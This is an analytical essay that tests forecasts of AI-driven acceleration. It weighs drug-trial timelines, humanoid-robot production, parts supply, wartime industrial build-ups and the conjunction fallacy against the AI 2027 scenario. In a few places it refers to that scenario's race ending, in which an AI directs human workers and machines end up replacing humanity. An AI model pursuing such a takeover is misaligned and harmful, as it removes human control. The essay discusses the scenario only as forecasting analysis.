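Mathematics shows how fast AI can move when all the work can be done on a computer. The best count is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, 32 of the top 100 were solved, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

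These results are strong evidence of what AI can do. Specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems, often for decades, so a model couldn't have solved them by repeating what it had memorised. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI didn't succeed mainly by searching for them.

But OpenAI could also afford many failed attempts. In October it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI paid about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A computer can also check many of the answers, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that verifies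 each logical step.

Medicine has a similar success rate, with roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaching the market, but a late failure can take several years and cost tens of millions of dollars. A mathematical problem also contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the existing literature may not reveal that a new molecule damages the liver of one patient in 500. Even an AI that reasoned perfectly from everything biologists know could still have to wait for someone to give the drug to patients.

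Solving math problems also doesn't change the economy directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no immediate practical uses for the October results, though he expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them.

### How long a drug takes

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials. The phase lengths and sizes below are the usual ranges given by the US Food and Drug Administration. The other lengths are typical industry figures.

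| Stage | Usual length | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target, designing a molecule, testing it in cells and animals | 3–6 years | Most of the design, less of the testing |
| Phase 1: safety, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | Little |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred people | Several months to 2 years | Choice of dose and patients |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in 300 to 3,000 people | 1–4 years | Recruitment, paperwork and analysis |
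| Regulator's review | 8–12 months | Writing and reading the application |

A drug might spend four years in the first stage, six in trials (including the gaps between phases) and one in review, for a total of eleven. If AI cuts the first stage to one year, the total falls to eight, so the drug arrives 1.4 times as fast. If recruitment, paperwork and analysis take up half of the trial time and AI halves that too, the total falls to six and a half years, and the drug still arrives only 1.7 times as fast.

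Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, follows this pattern. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and the molecule to target it with, and reported that this took about 18 months. Phase 1 began in early 2022. A Phase 2 trial followed 71 patients for 12 weeks, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.

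In July 2026, Insilico Medicine announced a Phase 3 trial in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), and the first patient received a dose about two months later. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) reports that the trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and measure how much lung capacity they lose over 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Rentosertib would then have spent about eight years in trials and review, after a year and a half of design.

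AI could help the 47 centres find suitable patients sooner. But the trial can't finish until 52 weeks after the last patient starts, unless the regulator accepts an earlier sign of benefit.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Some scientists already see work piling up at the later stages of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

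*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall's article in *Scientific American*, reports that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. About 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as physical experiments. The researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the scientists estimated the hours saved themselves.

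A backlog of untested hypotheses can also grow whether or not AI is speeding up discovery. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten is right. If AI gives it 200 hypotheses instead of 20, the laboratory still makes one discovery a year and its backlog grows. If AI also picks out the better ones, so that three in ten of those it tests are right, the laboratory makes three discoveries a year with the same equipment, and the backlog grows just as fast.

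More publications would be even weaker evidence of progress. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers had been doubling in under two years, while one design, the transformer, had dominated the field for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. Their citation study found that new ideas struggle more in larger fields, and limited attention is one likely reason. A researcher who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only a fiftieth of one that publishes 10,000, and will tend to stick to the famous papers.

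AI could relieve that shortage, since it can read all 10,000. It could also make the problem worse, and the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a tilt towards safer questions. The objection doesn't apply to djbinder's count, which measures progress on problems mathematicians already considered important, however many papers it took.

### Experiments on people and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor think that some of the most valuable knowledge is about people and organisations, and that AI will probably have to experiment on them to learn more. They expect hard limits on how fast AI can gain this knowledge, because the experiments can harm society. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow such experiments to multiply quickly.

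To learn how people behave when they are guaranteed an income for 20 years, for example, someone has to promise 20 years of payments and then keep watching. A trial in one town can't show what would happen to wages and prices if the whole country took part. If a government tries the policy nationally and it fails, it harms millions of people. Researchers would also have no identical country without the policy to use as a comparison.

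The argument is weaker for smaller questions. Online companies constantly show different versions of a page to different customers and learn within days which one sells more. Governments also hold decades of records on taxes, schools and health that nobody has fully analysed, and AI could find useful comparisons in them without new experiments. These records help only with policies that resemble ones already tried, so they would not help with policies for an economy run largely by AI.

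### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known case for rapid progress in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. The essay lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects these limits to constrain progress severely at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore unfair to cite the essay's central prediction as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks.

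In the essay, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after such an AI first exists.

One of Amodei's reasons is that a few discoveries, many of them new tools and techniques, drive most progress in biology, and that some of these came much later than they could have. Biologists noticed the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into a general tool. Much of that delay came from waiting for someone to have the right ideas, and AI could shorten that wait.

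Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect their effect. The number of patients needed does fall with the square of the effect, so if a trial needs 320 patients to detect one effect, it needs only about 80 to detect one twice as large. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, went from a genetic sequence to authorised use in under a year. But governments also paid for factories before the results were in, and infections were so common that the trials produced results within months. Safety testing is harder to speed up, because a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000 has only a 27% chance of appearing at all among 320 people taking a drug.

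Running trials in parallel would produce more drugs, but not sooner. Suppose Amodei's AI arrives at the start of 2030 and each drug needs seven years of trials and review. Only drugs that enter trials by the end of 2032 can reach patients by the end of 2039. There could be many of them, but all would have been designed before anyone had seen how the others turned out. Amodei accepts that some experiments must be done in sequence, which is why he predicts a century of progress in a decade and not in a year. Parallel trials also compete for patients. A hundred drugs for the same lung disease, each with a trial the size of rentosertib's, would need 32,000 patients.

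Choosing better experiments would ease both problems, and early signs suggest that AI can do it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, picked two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's picks worked and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are a tiny sample, they were tested only on cells, and the company chose which example to publicize. But nine in ten drugs fail, so even a modest improvement in choosing them would matter a great deal.

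Simulation could replace some experiments, but it needs data from earlier ones. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes because laboratories had spent decades measuring them, and no comparable record exists of what drugs do throughout the body. Automated laboratories could produce such data faster. Google DeepMind is investing in them but concedes that they suit only some fields and that cells still need time to grow. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist whom Hall interviewed, says they are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

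Faster regulation would do most to shorten the waits caused by paperwork and queues. Together with better drugs, it might cut trials and review from seven years to three. If design took another year, Amodei's decade would have room for two full generations of drugs and part of a third. That would be extraordinary progress, but whether it amounted to a century's worth would depend on how much AI learned from each round.

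*AI 2027* already allows for slow drug trials, so they are a weak objection to it. Its robot economy depends on engineering, where tests usually take days or months and rarely need patients. The useful figures for any step in such a scenario are how long one test takes and how many tests must be done in sequence. Ten tests of a month each fit into a year, but three tests of three years each take nine years, regardless of how many AIs are available.

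## Checking how fast robots and factories could be built

Engineering tests may be quick, but production can't start until the factories are built. In the *AI 2027* scenario, new industrial zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence arrives.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

The scenario's slowdown ending gives the most detail. In February 2028 the United States and China announce the special economic zones. AIs design new robots at superhuman speed, but companies still have to buy and assemble equipment, then make and transport the machines, so the bottleneck is physical. *AI 2027* notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so a company that bought a tenth of the car factories and converted them might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts doing this and is projected to make a million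 robots a month by mid-year. By May the zones are running and the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement.

In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028. Agent-5 instructs the human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster. By early 2030 it has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

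The million robots are not all humanoids. The slowdown ending also lists autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, so how far the world is from a million a month depends on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate production in 2025 as follows:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
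|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The useful measure of current robot production counts humanoids, arms and other machines that could do industrial work. Including vacuum cleaners brings the total to well over a million robots a month, but they can't build factories.

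### Counting the doublings

If the world makes 20,000 humanoid robots a year, output would have to grow 600-fold to reach a million a month, or 12 million a year. That is about 9.2 doublings, which would take about nine years at one doubling a year, or a little over two years at one doubling a quarter.

Actual output is now higher. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. The third-quarter figure equals 64,000 a year, which leaves about 7.6 doublings.

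Other counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of the year differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and Counterpoint's 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. According to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), the research firm IDC counted more than 19,000 from China, which implies about 24,500 worldwide. The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from the head of an industry body quoted in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The highest count is only about twice the lowest, so choosing between them changes the answer by about one doubling.

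How the robots are used matters more. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Another 19% went to guide and shop-assistant roles, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. By Counterpoint's count, about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in six months, a rate of about 8,000 a year.

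This table shows how many years it would take to reach 12 million a year:

| Starting output per year | Doublings needed | One every 12 months | Every 8 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (illustration) | 9.2 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 64,000 (all humanoids, third quarter of 2026) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 8,000 (humanoids for factories and warehouses) | 10.6 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

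Counterpoint counted nearly four times as many humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, so shipments were doubling about every six months. The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling about every eight months. If either pace continued, output would reach a million humanoids a month in 2030 or 2031, only two or three years after the date in *AI 2027*.

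That is a weak basis for a forecast, because growth from a few thousand units is much easier than growth from a few million. Denain and Rivière think the current trend for humanoids is probably anomalous, since most buyers want them for research or marketing. They suppose the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months, in which case output would reach roughly 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. To match the scenario, output would then have to grow 60-fold over the next year, doubling every two months.

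If four-legged robots and robotic arms also count, the starting figure rises to about 1.3 million a year. Output would then have to grow about ninefold in 2028, doubling slightly faster than every four months. Counting driverless cars too would make the target even easier to reach.

### Whether the robots can do the work

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks the industry is training humanoid robots the wrong way. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that videos of people working show how hands move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips struggle to pick up and light a match. Engineers had decades of experience recording sound and images before AI learned to recognise speech and objects, but they have no comparable experience with touch. Brooks expects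 that in 15 years most useful "humanoids" will move on wheels and have hands unlike ours.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, doubts that robots need such good hands (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). He points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. A production line designed for robots could fix tools directly to their arms, so the robots wouldn't need to grip them.

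Robots controlled by people are further evidence that the hardware is adequate for many jobs. A commenter in *How quickly could robots scale up*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine that students built from about $30,000 of parts. It could cook a meal, make a bed and empty a dishwasher when a person controlled it remotely, so the missing part for these jobs was software. But such demonstrations don't show how often a robot drops things, or whether it could keep up with a production line.

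Results from factories are encouraging but early. 杨 reports that robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, are working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. A wheeled two-armed robot from Galbot passed its acceptance test on a line at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. Another maker, UBTech, raised its 2026 shipment forecast for its main factory model from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000.

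Even if Brooks is right about hands, the robot economy could still grow, because much warehouse and factory work needs only simple grippers. His objection is stronger against the claim that robots will match human movement in general by May 2028. Much more dexterous hands would also require more parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus, with about 50 actuators each, could triple the number of gear sets per robot.

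### Parts, factories and power

Those gear sets, called reducers, are the tightest limit on humanoid production. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, plus others for smaller joints. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. Building a million humanoids a month would require 24 times the current production of both types.

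Other parts limit production at higher volumes. Existing output of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, would be enough for about 1.5 million humanoids, and existing output of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful at these volumes.

Reducer gears must be made to micrometre precision but don't require clean rooms, so suppliers can expand production. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. The 24-fold increase falls within that range, but the *AI 2027* scenario requires it by 2028. Shortages of specialised parts could therefore delay the scenario by two years, even if they don't stop it.

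Motors also need magnets, usually made with rare-earth metals. China makes about nine tenths of these magnets, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of some rare earths and magnets. An American industry building robots for an arms race with China would have to build its own supply or design motors that use weaker magnets. This makes the race ending harder to achieve, because the arms race that justifies the American zones would also threaten their supply of magnets.

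A new factory in China can take as little as six to nine months to build, according to Denain and Rivière, though 10 to 12 is more common. In most Western countries it takes at least two years. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months, so plants that OpenBrain bought in February 2028 would start making robots between August and December. That is too late for the slowdown ending's projection of a million robots a month by mid-year. The first robots could be finished by the race ending's date, but there would be little time to raise output.

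Floor space and workers are less of a problem. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Rich countries have that many workers, and most of the jobs don't require advanced skills.

Production of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, is harder to scale up because factories need machine tools to make more of them. Binder expects them to be in short supply early in a robot boom. Advanced chip production takes even longer to expand. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Robots would also compete for chips with the AI systems that do research.

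The robots would use little electricity. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at about 0.3 kilowatts. At that rate, 12 million robots running constantly would draw 3.6 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts *AI 2027* expects AI to use worldwide in 2026. Smelters, new factories and data centres would need much more. In Binder's model of a robot boom, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

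### Comparing it with the Second World War

*AI 2027* bases its rapid factory conversion on the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft. The companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, and many plants were producing for the war within months. American output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, a 16-fold increase, or one doubling a year.

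Ford's Willow Run plant shows why output lagged behind orders. Ford began building the plant in the spring of 1941 and finished the first complete bomber there in the autumn of 1942, but didn't reach a pace of one bomber an hour until 1944. Ford was using an existing design from an experienced aircraft company, though frequent changes to that design slowed production.

Denain and Rivière give yearly growth rates for several industries before and after a surge in demand. The last column converts the later rate into a doubling time:

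| Industry | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

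Robot output in *AI 2027* would have to grow faster than any of these, even counting robot arms and four-legged robots. The wartime firms also had some advantages over OpenBrain, including proven designs, staff who had made similar things for years, and suppliers who knew the parts. Aircraft makers had also been expanding to fill French and British orders before America entered the war. The scenario's robots are generations ahead of anything in production. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot said that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

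In other ways the robot industry would be better placed. A robot that could do most manual work would be worth far more to buyers than a car, and investors would pay for parts factories before anyone had placed orders. Robots and electric cars both use batteries, motors and electronics. In the scenario, AIs also watch every factory worker through cameras and explain how to install each piece of equipment, which no wartime manager could do.

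### The case for a fast build-up

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, makes the general case for fast industrial growth in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. This needs no new robots, because AI can redesign products, plan the work and teach people skills they lack. Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling their number about once a year with current technology. In the third, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

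Binder reaches the same one-year figure from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back new factories, and an economy could reinvest most of its output. Binder calculates that physical output would then double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If half of the output went to consumers instead, it would double every 20 months.

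This estimate is cautious in assuming no new technology. It also leaves out work that people might want humans to keep doing, such as babysitting, because making more machines doesn't require it. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder estimates roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

But Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has robots and automated factories. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, while robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. *AI 2027* also uses a doubling time of about a year for a fully autonomous robot economy, so the disagreement is mainly about how quickly the first factories could be built.

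Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, estimates how many robots car factories could make by comparing the weights of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if conversion loses half of the capacity, the car industry could be making nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. By this method, a tenth of American car plants could make about 940,000 robots a month, close to the scenario's figure of one million and far above its first estimate of 100,000.

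Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Much of a car is pressed steel, while a robot is full of joints, and LessWrong readers objected that a robot needs more motors than a car. One reader pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need over 20 times the usual maintenance. Todd accepted a twofold correction for complexity but noted that the estimates were only meant to be right to within a factor of ten. Todd also relayed a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. Todd calculates that without the car plants, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years at one doubling a year.

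In the same discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that a wartime effort run by people could reach a billion a year in about five years, and that a superintelligence-run effort could do so in about a year. Todd doubted that there had been tenfold growth every year for five years during the war, but agreed that superintelligence might speed things up another fivefold.

Denain and Rivière forecast how many humanoid robots a year could be made by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027 and ordinary managers and engineers ran the expansion. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. *AI 2027* has production reach a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which lies between the last two estimates. If those robots were all humanoids, superintelligence would have to do in one year what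 people might do in three with some luck.

Todd guesses that superintelligence could make a build-up two to ten times as fast as past ones, a range that includes a threefold gain, but nobody has tested this guess. AI can keep suppliers informed, avoid design mistakes and run many projects at once, which would shorten the gaps between steps. It is less clear whether AI could shorten the time needed to make, install and adjust a machine tool. Robots that build robots wouldn't help much in 2028, because Todd, like Denain and Rivière, expects this effect to become important only later.

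In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a sceptic talking to Ajeya Cotra expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Raising production from today's 64,000 humanoids a year to even 100 million a year over that period would mean doubling it every one to two years. Several wartime industries grew faster, so 10 to 20 years looks too long for robots that could really replace workers. The estimate is more reasonable if early models break often or need people nearby.

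The scenario's later growth is harder to defend than its first million robots. In *AI 2027*, economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold over a few years, which would cut the doubling time from 20 years to about eight months. If robot output doubled at that pace from a million a month, the zones would build about 25 million more robots by early 2030, fewer than there are cars in Germany. Filling large parts of the ocean would require much faster doubling. The scenario suggests that this might eventually be possible because some plants and insects double in weeks, but no factory has doubled nearly that fast.

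In *AI 2027*, slow construction would delay the robot economy but not superintelligence, because better algorithms produce superintelligence before the new factories exist. Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect a slow cycle in which better AI automates chip factories, which then make better AI possible.

### Data centres as a test of fast construction

Data centres are a good test of how fast construction can go when money is plentiful, because AI companies want them as quickly as possible. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. This took 122 days, much less than a normal project takes, partly because the building already existed. The local grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines, and residents and civil-rights groups objected to the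 pollution.

New power supplies usually take longer than that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. A company can avoid some of this wait by generating its own electricity, but then it needs turbines or solar panels and permission to install them.

Local opposition to data centres has also grown. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of these votes, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). It won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

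Opposition is probably strongest in the places that hold such votes, so the results don't show that most Americans would block a data centre. Developers can also look for another town. Binder makes the same argument about robots: if one state bans them, the factories will go to another, and China may accept them even if America doesn't. This competition makes a permanent ban unlikely, but finding a new site and grid connection can still delay a company by a year or more.

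Robot factories would probably face stronger opposition than data centres, since they would threaten jobs as well as raise electricity bills. In the slowdown ending, most of the public wants AI development to stop in March 2028, and OpenBrain's net approval is around minus 20%. The zones still open on time because both governments fear losing an arms race. Without that fear, Congress would have to override local objections in an election year to make robots that many voters expected to take their jobs.

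## Combining the steps of a scenario into one probability

Rapid automation requires overcoming every bottleneck. If a scenario depends on several uncertain steps, the chance that all of them happen is lower than the chance that any single one does. How much lower depends on how the steps affect one another. Forecasters can overestimate a scenario's chances by believing a detailed story too readily, or underestimate a plausible scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps down to almost zero.

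### The conjunction rule

The chance that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of B given that A has happened. It can't be more than 1, so A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. This is called the conjunction rule. For a longer chain, you multiply together the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If a scenario has twenty steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is about 12% (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

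Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but it often makes it seem more likely to readers. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In one version, 85% made this mistake.

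Professional forecasters made this mistake too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the second outcome included the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made a suspension easier to imagine.

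Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, repeated the Linda experiment and found that fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly. Far fewer did when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. Public argument about a scenario may therefore correct some of the bias, but someone who reads the scenario alone doesn't get that help.

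Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but could badly mislead anyone who used them to estimate probabilities. Part of the problem is that a plan made of likely steps makes a good story, while many unlikely events could each make it fail. An AI company going from one model to the next on schedule is easier to picture than the particular war, recession or technical dead end that would stop it.

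Marcus uses the Linda experiment to argue that *AI 2027* is convincing mainly because of its storytelling, not its forecasting. He complains that the scenario has no serious account of the alternatives and no probabilities for its critical steps, such as making agents reliable, inventing new forms of AI memory, and a series of specific political choices.

Marcus's calculation treats eight steps as independent and gives each a 5% chance, but the result changes greatly if earlier steps make later ones more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each later one has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined probability is about 0.04%, ten million times his figure. That is still tiny, but it is the chance that everything happens as written, up to machines replacing humanity. Marcus says that a late step would move the timetable back, so most of the remaining 99.96% could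 be similar futures that arrive later.

He also points out that, even without multiplying probabilities, the scenario can't be more likely than its first step, the arrival of a superhuman coder by 2027. The scenario's appendix gave three forecasts for that step, and only one put the chance as high as 50%.

### Ten factors and a 0.4% chance

The best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of every step in a scenario is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

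They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that companies have deployed at scale. A superhuman AI that cost more than human workers would not count. The table gives their probability estimate for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and a second figure halfway between that estimate and 100%.

| Step, by 2043 | Paper's estimate | Halfway to 100% |
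|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 85% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 85% |
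| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

The second column's total is thirty times the first's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite people to substitute their own numbers and predict that readers will struggle to get above 10%. But the halfway figures give a total above 10%, and they aren't extreme, since they still leave a 42% chance of failure at the cost step and 30% at the learning step.

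Most of the pessimism comes from the five technical steps, whose probabilities multiply to about 1.1%. The cost step, at 16%, lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, so AGI would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They give an 80% chance that AGI's needs will be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. A bell curve with that spread gives about a 17% chance that AGI will need so little computation, close to their 16%.

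Erdil and Besiroglu, however, estimate in their work on explosive growth that the hardware needed to match one brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. Spread over three years of constant use, that is less than a dollar an hour before electricity. If they are right, and AI software can match the brain's efficiency, this step is close to certain. Raising its probability to 100% and changing nothing else increases the total from 0.4% to 2.5%.

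The calculation also includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck. For example, an arms race might bring in vast government investment, or an expensive early AGI might help design a cheap one. If three such events each had a 1% chance of making a timetable succeed when it would otherwise fail, the total would rise to about 3.4%, although the paper calls even 3% unlikely. When the main estimate is this close to zero, small chances of other routes can add more to the total than the main estimate does.

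The 0.4% is also a poor guide to the early part of *AI 2027*, in which one company has superintelligence before there are cheap robots, and the superintelligence doesn't have to cost less than $25 an hour. The paper's figure applies to the last part of the scenario, when AI takes over most work throughout the economy, and its deadline for that is sixteen years after the year in the scenario's title.

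### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has warned against both overestimating and underestimating the probability of a scenario with many steps. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In a later post, he described the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability.

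The main example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implied about a 2% chance of winning it. By the time of Yudkowsky's post, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

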